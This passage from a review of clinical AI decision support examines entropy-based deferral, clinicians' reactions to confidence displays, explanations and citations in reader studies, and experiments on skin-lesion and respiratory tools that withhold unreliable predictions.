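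The measure of uncertainty helps to explain the result. The researchers used *entropy*, which for a single condition with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when the predicted probability is 50%, and it falls to 0.47 at 10% and 0.19 at 3%. If a patient has a rare condition and the model gives it a probability of 3%, the prediction is badly wrong but looks safe because its entropy is low. The system keeps that case and defers cases with higher entropy that the model may well have got right.

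Lechuga López and colleagues blame severe miscalibration that the usual average hides. The main model's overall calibration error averaged about 2%, but the error was 49% among patients who had the condition and 9% among those who didn't. However, even the perfectly calibrated but useless tool that prints "6%" for every lesion would have an error of 94 percentage points among malignant lesions. The 49% therefore partly reflects how poorly the model separated patients with a condition from those without it. Better calibration alone wouldn't fix that, and temperature scaling left the average AUC under deferral at 0.71.

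Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised that average to 0.76, but the improvements for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant, and the overall calibration error rose to about 5%. The study used one set of hospital data and no skin images. Some of the drop in AUC may be a side effect of deferral, which can leave very few patients with the condition among the remaining cases.

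The same problem would arise in the skin clinic. The tool calls a lesion positive at 10%, but entropy is highest at 50%, so most of the lesions that an entropy rule sent to a dermatologist first would already be going to the urgent clinic. The melanoma on the woman's foot, scored at 3%, would count as one of the tool's more confident results. A rule that picked out lesions scored just below the threshold, such as between 5% and 10%, would make more sense, but it would also miss her melanoma.

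Sending a case to a human helps only if the human is more likely than the model to be right. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe *learning to defer*, in which developers train the system to predict whether the expert or the model will do better on each case. In the Stanford study, the dermatologists found more of the cancers on dark skin than the classifiers did but still missed many. A system built on the assumption that the specialist is always right would therefore overstate the benefit of deferral for those patients. In the running example, the dermatologist should therefore review the confident negatives as well as the flagged cases, and the developer should report how many of the cancers the tool missed would have been flagged.

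## Surveys and reader studies with clinicians

Clinicians say they want to know how accurate an AI tool is and where it fails before they trust it. Reader studies can test whether this information changes their decisions, but few have isolated the effect of showing a tool's confidence.

### What clinicians ask for

Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked Australian dermatologists and trainees what they would need to know to trust an AI tool. The table gives the share who rated each item essential or highly important.

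| Information about the tool | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and performance | 91% |
| Limitations | 90% |
| Datasets and populations | 82% |
| Intended purpose | 81% |
| Benefits | 78% |

Only 122 people completed the survey, a response rate of 16.2%, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to reply. More than half of respondents (57%) had never used AI in clinical work, and 41% felt unable to judge its accuracy.

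The ratings give a designer limited help. Respondents didn't have to choose between the items, so the survey doesn't show which belong on the first screen and which can wait for a second page. All five items also describe the tool in general, not how likely the diagnosis is for a particular patient. A more useful finding is that about half the respondents (52%) said a diagnostic support tool should make no more errors than the best dermatologist. A limitations statement should therefore give both the tool's sensitivity and dermatologists' performance on the same lesions, so that readers can see whether the tool meets that standard.

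Partridge (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them in Australia and New Zealand, for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*. Seven of the clinicians were melanographers, technicians who photograph patients' skin and look for suspicious lesions. Most of the 30 had already used AI tools, in research or with patients. One dermatologist wanted details of the training images, the test results and the clinical validation, and added, "I need to know the limitations, because there are always limitations."

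The interviewees used AI at different points in a decision. Some treated its output as one piece of information among many. Others made up their minds first and used it as a check, or consulted it only about lesions that still puzzled them. Several worried about beginners who let the tool guide them from the start, and three experienced melanographers had seen new colleagues do this. One dermatologist had expected beginners to benefit most from AI but had come to believe the opposite, because users need experience to recognise when it is wrong.

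A result page could support the cautious approach by hiding the result until the physician has recorded an impression of the lesion. In most of the reader studies below, participants first answer without the tool, so the studies may underestimate how strongly a result sways someone who sees it before forming an opinion, as the physician in the running example does.

In the interviews, a dermatologist also described a program that circled every small change in a patient's moles, including unimportant ones. The clinic now turns it off and compares the photographs by eye. Clinics could easily turn off a detector for unfamiliar images too if it is wrong five times out of six.

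### Learning how accurate a tool is

Accuracy topped the survey's list, and one large experiment shows how much a tool's track record affects physicians. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, along with trainees and other doctors, for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Participants looked at a photograph, typed up to three diagnoses and then saw one disease suggested by a classifier. They could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. Most photographs showed rashes and similar conditions. Only one of the eight main diseases was a cancer, a skin lymphoma that can look like a rash.

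The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two classifiers. The first was right 47% of the time. The second was the same program with many of its errors secretly corrected, which raised its accuracy to 84%. The researchers didn't tell the physicians either figure, but showed them the correct diagnosis after each image, so they could work out how accurate the suggestions were.

On 236 images, both classifiers made the same suggestion. Dermatologists changed their answers in 47% of these cases with the better classifier and 40% with the weaker one. For primary care physicians, the figures were 61% and 54%. Since the images and suggestions were identical, the difference must come from what physicians had learned about the classifier on other images. A difference of seven percentage points is modest when one classifier is right nearly twice as often, though the analysis covered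 only ten images per physician. In a clinic, physicians often wait weeks for a biopsy result and never get a confirmed diagnosis for most benign lesions, so the page would have to report the classifier's track record. The experiment didn't test whether a printed accuracy figure would have the same effect as direct experience.

The order of the three buttons, which the researchers also varied randomly, had a larger effect. When the button that made the suggestion the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, physicians chose it 9 percentage points less often. The accuracy of their leading diagnosis was then 12 points lower among dermatologists and 7 points lower among primary care physicians. For comparison, help from the weaker classifier raised accuracy on the main diseases by 9 points in both groups, from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care physicians.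 Anyone who compares two ways of showing confidence therefore needs to keep the rest of the page the same.

### Help from the tool on light and dark skin

Without help, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 5 percentage points less accurate on brown and black skin (phototypes V–VI) than on lighter skin (I–IV), and primary care physicians' were 3 points less accurate. The classifier's suggestions increased this gap by about 5 points among primary care physicians, but Groh and colleagues found no significant increase among dermatologists.

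The classifier was about equally accurate on all skin tones, so primary care physicians seem to have made less use of equally good suggestions when the skin was dark. Groh and colleagues propose that a suggestion makes physicians consider a disease they hadn't thought of, and that generalists often don't know what they can rule out on dark skin. In line with this, primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin, even before they saw a suggestion.

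This means that physicians using a skin-lesion classifier could still miss more cancers on dark skin even if its developer closed every gap found in the earlier tests on stored images. A maker who claims that a tool works equally well for everyone should therefore report results by skin tone both for the classifier alone and for physicians using it. The finding is only indirect evidence about moles and melanomas, which look quite different from rashes. But it supports sending photographs of dark skin to a dermatologist whatever the tool's result, since the assistance didn't significantly widen the gap among dermatologists.

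When the suggestion was wrong, the physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases. The rate was this low partly because in most cases their initial diagnosis was already wrong. If dermatologists were initially right in 27% of these cases, as they were on the main diseases overall, then 2% of all the cases would be about 7% of the ones they had right. For primary care physicians, who were initially right 13% of the time, it would be about 15%.

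### Probabilities for each diagnosis

Groh and colleagues' page showed only the name of a disease. Tschandl, Rinner and their colleagues compared more informative displays in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). They asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, to sort dermoscopic images into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of the displays.

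| Display | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| One probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Rose | 4.5 seconds |

Similar images took the most time and brought no benefit, and participants opened fewer of them as the study went on. The single probability's failure is easier to explain, because a participant who sees "84% malignant" still has to decide whether the lesion is a melanoma, a basal cell carcinoma or a third type of malignant or precancerous growth. The physician in the running example only has to decide how soon a dermatologist should see the lesion. Tschandl and Rinner point out that a single probability may suit yes-or-no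 decisions, such as whether to take a biopsy. Their result doesn't settle which display is better for referrals.

A full list could even mislead the physician. When participants changed their minds, they nearly always switched to the classifier's top diagnosis, and diagnoses with low probabilities had little influence. For the man's forearm spot, the list would start with 61% for a harmless mole, followed by 20% for melanoma. A physician who focuses on the first line will conclude that the spot is a harmless mole, although 20% is twice the referral threshold. The study rewarded participants for naming the most likely disease, so they had good reason to focus on the top diagnosis. A physician deciding on a referral might read further down the list, but a page that puts the melanoma probability and the referral advice first wouldn't depend on the physician doing so.

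Participants switched to the classifier's first choice more often when the classifier gave it a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. The researchers judged how sure participants were by how quickly they had answered. Participants changed 15% of the diagnoses they seemed sure of and 37.5% of the others. Experts gained about 13 percentage points in accuracy on lesions they were unsure about and nothing on those they were sure about. The least experienced participants often accepted contrary advice even when they had seemed sure of their answer.

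The researchers altered the classifier's output to find out what happens when it is wrong. If it had ranked the correct diagnosis first, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first instead. Among 155 participants, a median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a median loss of 6.3, and participants at every level of experience did worse. This was a harsh test, because the wrong diagnoses apparently received the high probabilities of the right ones. A well-calibrated classifier would usually give its errors lower probabilities, which might make users more cautious. The test is a better guide to what happens when an unfamiliar image gets a high score and no flag.

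A smaller part of the study was closer to clinical practice. Dermatologists reconsidered suspicious lesions from patients they had already treated, without knowing they had seen the lesions before. When they saw the probabilities for each diagnosis on screen, they changed 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions from removal to monitoring. The researchers found no matching increase in harmful changes for malignant lesions. Some of the dermatologists might have changed their minds without the probabilities, because they had first examined the patient in person and were now looking at photographs.

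### Showing the classifier's confidence

A page can also show one diagnosis with the classifier's confidence in it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020) tested such a display with 12 German dermatologists. Each judged 100 images alone, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They later judged the same images again with the classifier's diagnosis and a confidence figure from 0% to 100%. Their average sensitivity rose from 59% to 75%, while specificity hardly changed (71% and 72%).

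The confidence figure was a good guide to when the classifier was right, but the dermatologists made little use of it. The table covers the images on which they had disagreed with the classifier.

| | Classifier's average confidence | Dermatologists who switched to its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 65% | 46% |
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 39% |

The classifier's confidence was about twice as high when it was right as when it was wrong, yet the dermatologists followed correct advice only slightly more often than wrong advice. They responded a little to the classifier's confidence, which averaged 63% when they switched and 54% when they didn't. The study was small, and each dermatologist had, on average, only about ten images that they got right and the classifier got wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the 39% runs from 23% to 56%.

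The scale may have made the figure harder to use. A confidence of 0% seems to have meant that the two diagnoses were equally likely, so 33% would mean a probability of about 66%. On that reading, the average confidence of 65% corresponds to a probability of 82%, which matches the classifier's accuracy. A reader who doesn't know this would probably take "33%" to mean that the diagnosis is more likely wrong than right.

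Words did no better than numbers in a larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). In three rounds, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatology trainees, judged about 15 lesions. They worked alone in the first round, saw the classifier's diagnosis in the second, and saw both the diagnosis and an explanation in the third. The explanation named features of the lesion, outlined them in the image and described the evidence for them as "strong" or "some". The researchers counted the classifier as certain if it had strong evidence for at least one feature. After each image, clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the classifier's, out of 10.

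| Clinicians' average rating | Classifier certain | Classifier uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Own confidence, certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 |
| Own confidence, certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 |
| Trust in the classifier, certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 |
| Trust in the classifier, certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 |

When the classifier's certainty was displayed, clinicians were 0.13 points more confident in cases where it was certain than in cases where it wasn't. This difference was statistically significant but tiny, and it was 0.07 points even when the certainty was hidden. Trust didn't depend on the classifier's certainty.

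The wording may explain much of this. "Some evidence" sounds like mild support, and it referred to features such as black dots at the edge of the lesion rather than to the diagnosis. To recognise an uncertain diagnosis, clinicians had to notice that the explanation contained no strong evidence for any feature. Even strong evidence for one feature didn't make the diagnosis certain, because the classifier needed at least two melanoma features to call a lesion a melanoma. A plain sentence such as "The tool is unsure about this lesion" might have had more effect.

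Clinicians' confidence rose by 12% and their trust by 18% from the second round to the third. Their accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%, which could easily be chance. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the gains in confidence and trust, but patients benefit only if clinicians' decisions improve.

A confidence score can't alert users to errors that the tool makes with high confidence. Wang and colleagues, whose detector for unfamiliar images rebuilds each image from its features, also showed five medical experts nine pictures of blood cells, each with a prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with these wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance. That is plausible, but they had chosen the pictures so that three of the six wrong predictions had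 low uncertainty scores, which would encourage the experts to accept them. The rate of agreement is worrying, but the experts never judged the pictures without scores, so we can't tell whether the scores helped or harmed their judgment.

### Which studies varied the confidence display

To measure the effect of a confidence display, researchers need to show the same diagnoses with and without it and change nothing else. None of the five studies so far did this.

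| Study | Confidence on the page | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and Rinner | Shown as probabilities in two of the displays | Different forms of output |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | Added in the third round | Diagnosis alone with diagnosis, explanation and certainty |
| Maron and colleagues | Always shown | No help with help |
| Wang and colleagues | Always shown | Before and after an explanation of the uncertainty |
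| Groh and colleagues | Not shown | Two levels of accuracy and two button orders |

Tschandl and Rinner came closest to isolating the effect of showing confidence, because they varied how they displayed the classifier's output. But they had no group that saw only the name of the most likely disease, so their study can't show how much of the benefit came from the numbers. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians saw the classifier's certainty and its explanations together, and all of them went through the rounds in the same order, so the effect of certainty can't be separated from the effects of the explanations or the order.

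Comparing results across studies can't fill this gap. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a 2024 review, lists the output that each study showed its readers. One study showed a diagnosis with a probability, for example, and another showed the top three diagnoses. But the studies also used different classifiers, images and clinicians, any of which could explain why one tool helped more than another.

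Statements of a tool's limitations have been tested even less. Maron and colleagues told their dermatologists the classifier's overall performance, and Chanda and colleagues gave theirs its sensitivity and specificity. Neither study compared these dermatologists with others who used the classifier without this information, and neither tested a warning that the tool does badly on a particular kind of lesion. Yet knowing a tool's limitations was among the things the surveyed dermatologists most often called essential or highly important.

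*Human-AI Uncertainty Callibration for Improved Skin Lesion Segmentation*, a planned trial from the Copenhagen Academy for Medical Education and Simulation, will compare two ways of calculating uncertainty. According to its registration, 50 dermatologists will diagnose each case alone and then see the most likely diagnosis with an uncertainty figure. Half will see a figure from a standard model, and the other half will see one that also takes into account their own answers to a set of training cases, so two dermatologists could see different figures for the same lesion. In June 2026, the registry listed the trial as not yet enrolling.

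The investigators expect the personalised figures to make dermatologists more certain and help them correct more of their errors. Greater certainty helps only when the diagnosis is right, so the trial should also report how often dermatologists abandon a correct diagnosis. Because both groups will see an uncertainty figure, the trial can't establish whether showing one is better than showing none.

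### Explanations and citations

Explanations might help clinicians spot errors by revealing what a prediction depends on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 test of this idea by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to find the cause of patients' breathing failure from case descriptions with chest X-rays. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the rating.

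Without the model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Their heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, but showing clinicians these maps didn't restore the lost accuracy.

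The same could happen in a skin clinic if a heat map highlighted ink beside a mole. To benefit from the heat map, the physician would have to notice the highlighted area, realise that ink can't be a sign of cancer and discount the score, all during a short appointment. A direct warning, such as "This tool overestimates risk when there is ink on the skin", would be easier for the physician to use. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment shows that heat maps weren't enough, but it didn't test whether such a warning would work. Explanations didn't protect clinicians from errors in the 2024 melanoma study either. The clinicians agreed with 63% of the classifier's wrong diagnoses before seeing explanations and 68% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

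Chatbots often support their answers with citations, which can make wrong answers more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and had the chance to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

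The table shows what physicians did when only one side was right, grouped by whether they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | Source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

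Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, compared with 66% otherwise. But when CORA was wrong, finding a supporting source made physicians far more likely to give up a correct answer. A probability or an uncertainty flag could have the same effect. As it becomes more reliable, users have more reason to trust it and are less likely to question a confident error.

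The researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so the figures can't prove that the sources changed physicians' minds. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The wrong answers that came with plausible sources may also have concerned harder questions. The physicians' version of CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model, and other models were more accurate in the paper's own tests. With a better model, physicians would see fewer wrong answers but might also become less practised at catching them.

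### What reader studies leave out

Participants in most of these studies judged photographs without meeting the patient. One dermatologist told Partridge that judging a single image is an artificial version of the job, because a real patient may have 100 lesions and a range of risk factors. A melanographer listed details missing from a photograph, such as how long the spot has been there, whether it itches and how it feels. The dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' study included the right disease among their three guesses for only 38% of images, which the researchers attribute partly to the lack of this information. Clinicians with less information also have more to gain from a tool, so these studies may overstate how much it would help during an appointment.

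These studies also lack time pressure. In the 2024 melanoma study, participants had two weeks to complete each round and could stop and resume when they liked. A physician with a full waiting room may not read past the first line of the result page, and might rely on the tool more heavily or ignore it.

In a reader study, nobody is harmed if a participant gets an answer wrong, but in practice a physician who could face a complaint over a missed melanoma might refer every doubtful lesion, whatever the tool's result. Studies also tend to score diagnoses rather than what happens to the patient. In the melanoma study, clinicians could answer "nevus (excise)", meaning they thought the lesion was a harmless mole but would remove it anyway. The researchers counted this as a diagnosis of a harmless mole, so a clinician who chose it for a melanoma was marked wrong, although a real patient would have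 had the cancer removed. In the running example, a dermatologist would also review the case after the primary care physician and could correct some errors that a reader study counts as final.

The mix of cases is also unrealistic. Half the images in both melanoma studies were melanomas, and Maron and colleagues told their dermatologists this in advance. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 readers saw images in batches of ten, and each batch included four cancers or precancerous growths.

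Such a mix changes how often the tool's results are correct. If half the lesions were malignant, 76% of the example tool's positive results would be correct, compared with 17% if 6% were malignant, as in urgent UK referrals. One negative result in 15 would be a missed cancer, compared with one in 220. Physicians who learned to use the tool in the reader study would trust its positive results too much in the clinic. They would also see so few missed cancers there that they might stop checking negative results.

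The mix of cancerous and benign images also affects how large the benefit looks. The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study were 8.6 percentage points more accurate with the classifier's help. If they had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group of 1,000 patients with 60 melanomas, they would find 45 melanomas with the classifier instead of 36 without it, and raise 259 false alarms instead of 276. Their accuracy would rise by less than 3 points. Finding nine more melanomas would still be a major benefit, which is a good reason to report melanomas found and false alarms separately. Even these estimates may not hold, because dermatologists who know that half the images show cancer will probably call more lesions malignant than they would in a clinic.

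Simulations can reproduce some of the clinical conditions that surveys and reader studies lack. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians held spoken consultations with an AI-simulated patient that revealed symptoms only when asked. The researchers recorded how often physicians submitted diagnoses that matched the AI assistant's wrong suggestions. A similar simulation for skin lesions could set a realistic time limit, include few cancers and randomly vary whether the page shows the classifier's confidence. Researchers would still need a follow-up study in real clinics to find out whether patients with melanoma got treatment sooner.

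## Experiments on withholding an unreliable prediction

A tool that withholds its least reliable predictions spares the user some bad advice but leaves the user to interpret the missing prediction. Experiments suggest that when a tool withholds a prediction, people decide differently than they would have without the tool.

### The case for abstention

Kompa et al. compared abstention to a physician asking a colleague about a puzzling case. A tool that abstains can prompt its user to get a second opinion or collect more data. They noted in 2021 that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way of abstaining.

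A common formal version of the argument assigns a penalty of 0 to a right prediction, 1 to a wrong one, and α to abstaining, where α is between 0 and 1. If the tool has a probability e of being wrong about a lesion, the average penalty for predicting is e, so the tool should abstain whenever e is greater than α.

A skin-lesion tool should penalize a missed cancer more than an unneeded referral. The 10% referral threshold implies that one missed cancer is as bad as nine unneeded referrals. If an unneeded referral has a penalty of 1, then for a lesion with melanoma probability p, the average penalty is 9p for a negative result and 1 − p for a positive one. If abstaining has a penalty of 0.3, the tool should abstain when p is between 3.3% and 70%. The melanoma on the woman's foot, scored at 3%, would fall just below that range and get a negative result, so the tool also needs its separate check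 for unfamiliar images.

When developers weigh whether the tool should abstain, they have to count both the specialist's time and any errors people make after it abstains. They usually estimate those errors from decisions people made without the tool.

### What simulations assume

Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, simulated this method on 414 chest X-rays. Nine physicians had already judged X-rays from the set for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model classified each X-ray first, and a physician's earlier answer replaced the model's whenever the model was uncertain. The combination was 86.9% accurate, compared with 80.8% for physicians alone and 84.7% for the model alone.

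The gain over the model alone came from the 21% of X-rays on which the model was uncertain. Physicians read about 70% of these correctly and the model about 60%, and a ten-point advantage on a fifth of the X-rays adds about two points to overall accuracy. But the physicians didn't know that a model had been uncertain about these X-rays. If knowing this had made them seven points less accurate, most of the gain would have disappeared.

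Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated the clinicians' reactions too. They used emergency department records and assumed that clinicians would accept some of the model's warnings and ignore the rest. When the model hid a prediction, the clinician's recorded decision stood. For discharge decisions at one hospital, the clinicians' AUC was 0.905 and a realistic model's was 0.814. Showing every prediction lowered the clinicians' AUC to 0.814, while the best method of hiding predictions raised it to 0.914. For triage decisions, where the model was better than the clinicians, showing every prediction worked better than hiding some.

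Hiding predictions therefore helps most when the user is better than the tool, at least if users behave as the simulation assumes. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider how users interpret a missing alert. They also warn that users who learn the tool hides doubtful predictions may trust the rest too much.

### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to judge written cases of acute respiratory failure, as in the heat-map experiment. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. Each of the three diseases had its own standard treatment, and the model gave each a score from 0 to 100.

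Every clinician judged three cases without the tool and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of unreliable scores. Clinicians in the second group first had to tick a statement that the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

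The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to build the mechanism for hiding scores, so it was far better than any real detector. This let them study how clinicians react to abstention without the added problem of a poor detector. The mechanism hid 28 of 135 predictions, and the model was correct on only 10% of those 28. The table covers only these predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

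| | No tool | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
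| Unneeded treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

An August 2025 version of the paper gave slightly different accuracy figures: 66% with no tool, 56% with bad predictions shown and 64% with them hidden. It also reported 18% more missed diagnoses and 35% more missed treatments than with no tool. These are relative increases that match the table's rises from 39% to 46% and from 31% to 42%.

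The intervals are wide, probably because the 28 predictions came from only 23 patients, some much harder to diagnose than others. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference here, because the statistical model used to compare the conditions accounted for differences between patients and between clinicians. The comparison provides strong evidence that bad predictions did harm, since diagnostic and treatment accuracy both fell significantly.

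The evidence that hiding unreliable predictions undid the harm is weaker. Diagnostic accuracy returned almost to its original level, but treatment accuracy recovered less than half of its loss. Neither differed significantly from accuracy without the tool, but that doesn't prove they were equal to it. The paper also doesn't report a test that directly compares hiding the predictions with showing them.

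The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses wasn't. The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy in advance as the main outcome, and missed treatments were one of several other outcomes, so the rise in missed treatments needs to be confirmed in another study. The cases without the tool always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

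Clinicians missed about as many treatments with bad predictions hidden (42%) as with them shown (41%). Hiding them mainly reduced false alarms. A hospital that already uses such a tool might gain from hiding bad predictions, but it shouldn't assume its clinicians will miss as few cases as they would with no tool.

### Whether clinicians took silence as reassurance

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read "defers" as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, much as people take a missing alert as reassurance.

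If withholding a prediction reassured clinicians, they should have become less willing to diagnose the condition, whether or not the patient had it. Missed diagnoses would then rise and false positives would fall. Both changed in the expected direction by seven percentage points, though neither change was significant. Treatment decisions didn't follow this pattern, because clinicians failed to give needed treatments 11 percentage points more often but gave unneeded ones about as often as before. Reassurance alone can't explain why they became worse at telling who needed treatment.

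The researchers' other explanation is that the scores still on display drew attention away from the hidden condition. If the page shows a score of 85 for heart failure and hides the one for pneumonia, the clinician already has a likely cause for the patient's breathlessness and may not look hard for a second. Researchers could test this by checking whether clinicians missed the hidden condition more often when another condition had a high score, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

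Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder when the tool deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without the tool (1.17). They seem to have taken the message partly as a sign of difficulty, which fits poorly with the idea that it simply reassured them.

Experience with AI may help, but the evidence is mixed. Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used AI in practice, and from 35% to 37% among those who had. The gap was much smaller for missed diagnoses, which rose eight points in the first group and five in the second. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

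### Changing the message

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues varied what people were told when a model left the decision to them. They showed 198 people photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether an animal was present. Each person judged 80 images for which the model's prediction was too uncertain to use, 20 with each of four messages. The table gives the share of correct answers. The figures in the lower row are approximate, derived from averages in the paper.

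| | No notice of deferral | "AI model deferred" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but couldn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral notice made people concentrate harder, but didn't measure how long they spent on each image.

Without the notice, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. People and the model tended to make mistakes on the same images. When the model was right, most people would have been right anyway, so its prediction could help only the rest. Judging by the figures, adding the notice cancelled most of both effects, as if people largely ignored a prediction that came with a warning.

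The experiment put the prediction at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose images so that the model was right exactly half the time, whereas it was right on 58% of all the images it deferred. The paper also doesn't separate missed animals from false alarms, so the notice might have raised accuracy while increasing misses. The researchers doubt that the result will hold for other images, for other uses of AI or for experts.

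### Later experiments

Abstention can also change how people respond to the tool's later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed the decisions of 455 people who each worked through eight personal finance problems with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the page showed "No advice available" on two of the problems. Everyone then received the same kind of advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, those who had experienced abstention accepted this advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those who hadn't. Among the rest, the rates were 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

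Dermatologists might likewise pay more attention to a tool that doesn't comment on every mole. But the advice in this experiment was always good, so accepting more of it could only help. Dermatologists who accepted more of a skin classifier's advice would also accept more of its confident errors. The researchers also chose at random which problems got no advice, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when a tool abstains on the hard ones.

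*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who could see an AI answer were less inclined to admit that they didn't know, even in an experiment where all the AI answers were wrong. In another experiment, 812 people answered hard questions about films, and AI advice nearly doubled their confidence. A physician who sees even a doubtful prediction may similarly feel less need to ask a dermatologist.

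### What carries over to a skin clinic

A skin tool usually judges one lesion at a time, which makes it more like the wildlife task than the respiratory one. If the page hides all output for the only lesion, there is no other score to distract the physician. Distraction could still be a problem if the page hid only the melanoma line in a list of diagnoses, or withheld the result for one of several photographed lesions. For example, a score of 12% for a mole on the back could draw attention away from a blank result for a patch on the foot.

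The rise in missed treatments is the most worrying result for a skin tool. The experiment involved a different disease and a different kind of page, and nobody has yet repeated it with skin lesions. Until someone does, designers should assume that a blank result may make some physicians less careful.

A real detector would also hide many correct predictions. At its strictest setting, the example detector described earlier flags 58 of 1,000 photographs, 49 of which show familiar lesions. If the tool is right about 71.5% of familiar lesions, hiding all 58 results would hide about 35 correct ones. By contrast, only about one in ten hidden predictions was correct in the respiratory experiment.

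### Warn, hide or reroute

Designers can choose between three responses to a flagged photograph.

Showing the prediction with a warning keeps useful information when the flag is wrong, and a high melanoma score may deserve attention even if the image is unfamiliar. But a low score can mislead even with a warning. The woman's physician might have read "3%, but this image is unfamiliar" and remembered only the 3%. In the wildlife experiment, a warning removed most of the harm from wrong predictions, but people still did slightly better when they couldn't see the prediction.

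If the tool hides its prediction, the physician can't follow a false "low risk" but still has to decide what to do, perhaps with little experience of melanoma on the sole. If the physician takes the missing prediction as reassurance, the photographs may never reach a dermatologist.

**The system can hide the prediction and send the case to a dermatologist.** Every lesion in the running example should reach a dermatologist anyway. The system sends the photographs itself, with a deadline, so a physician who misinterprets the missing prediction can't stop the review. The physician should still be able to make an urgent referral at once.

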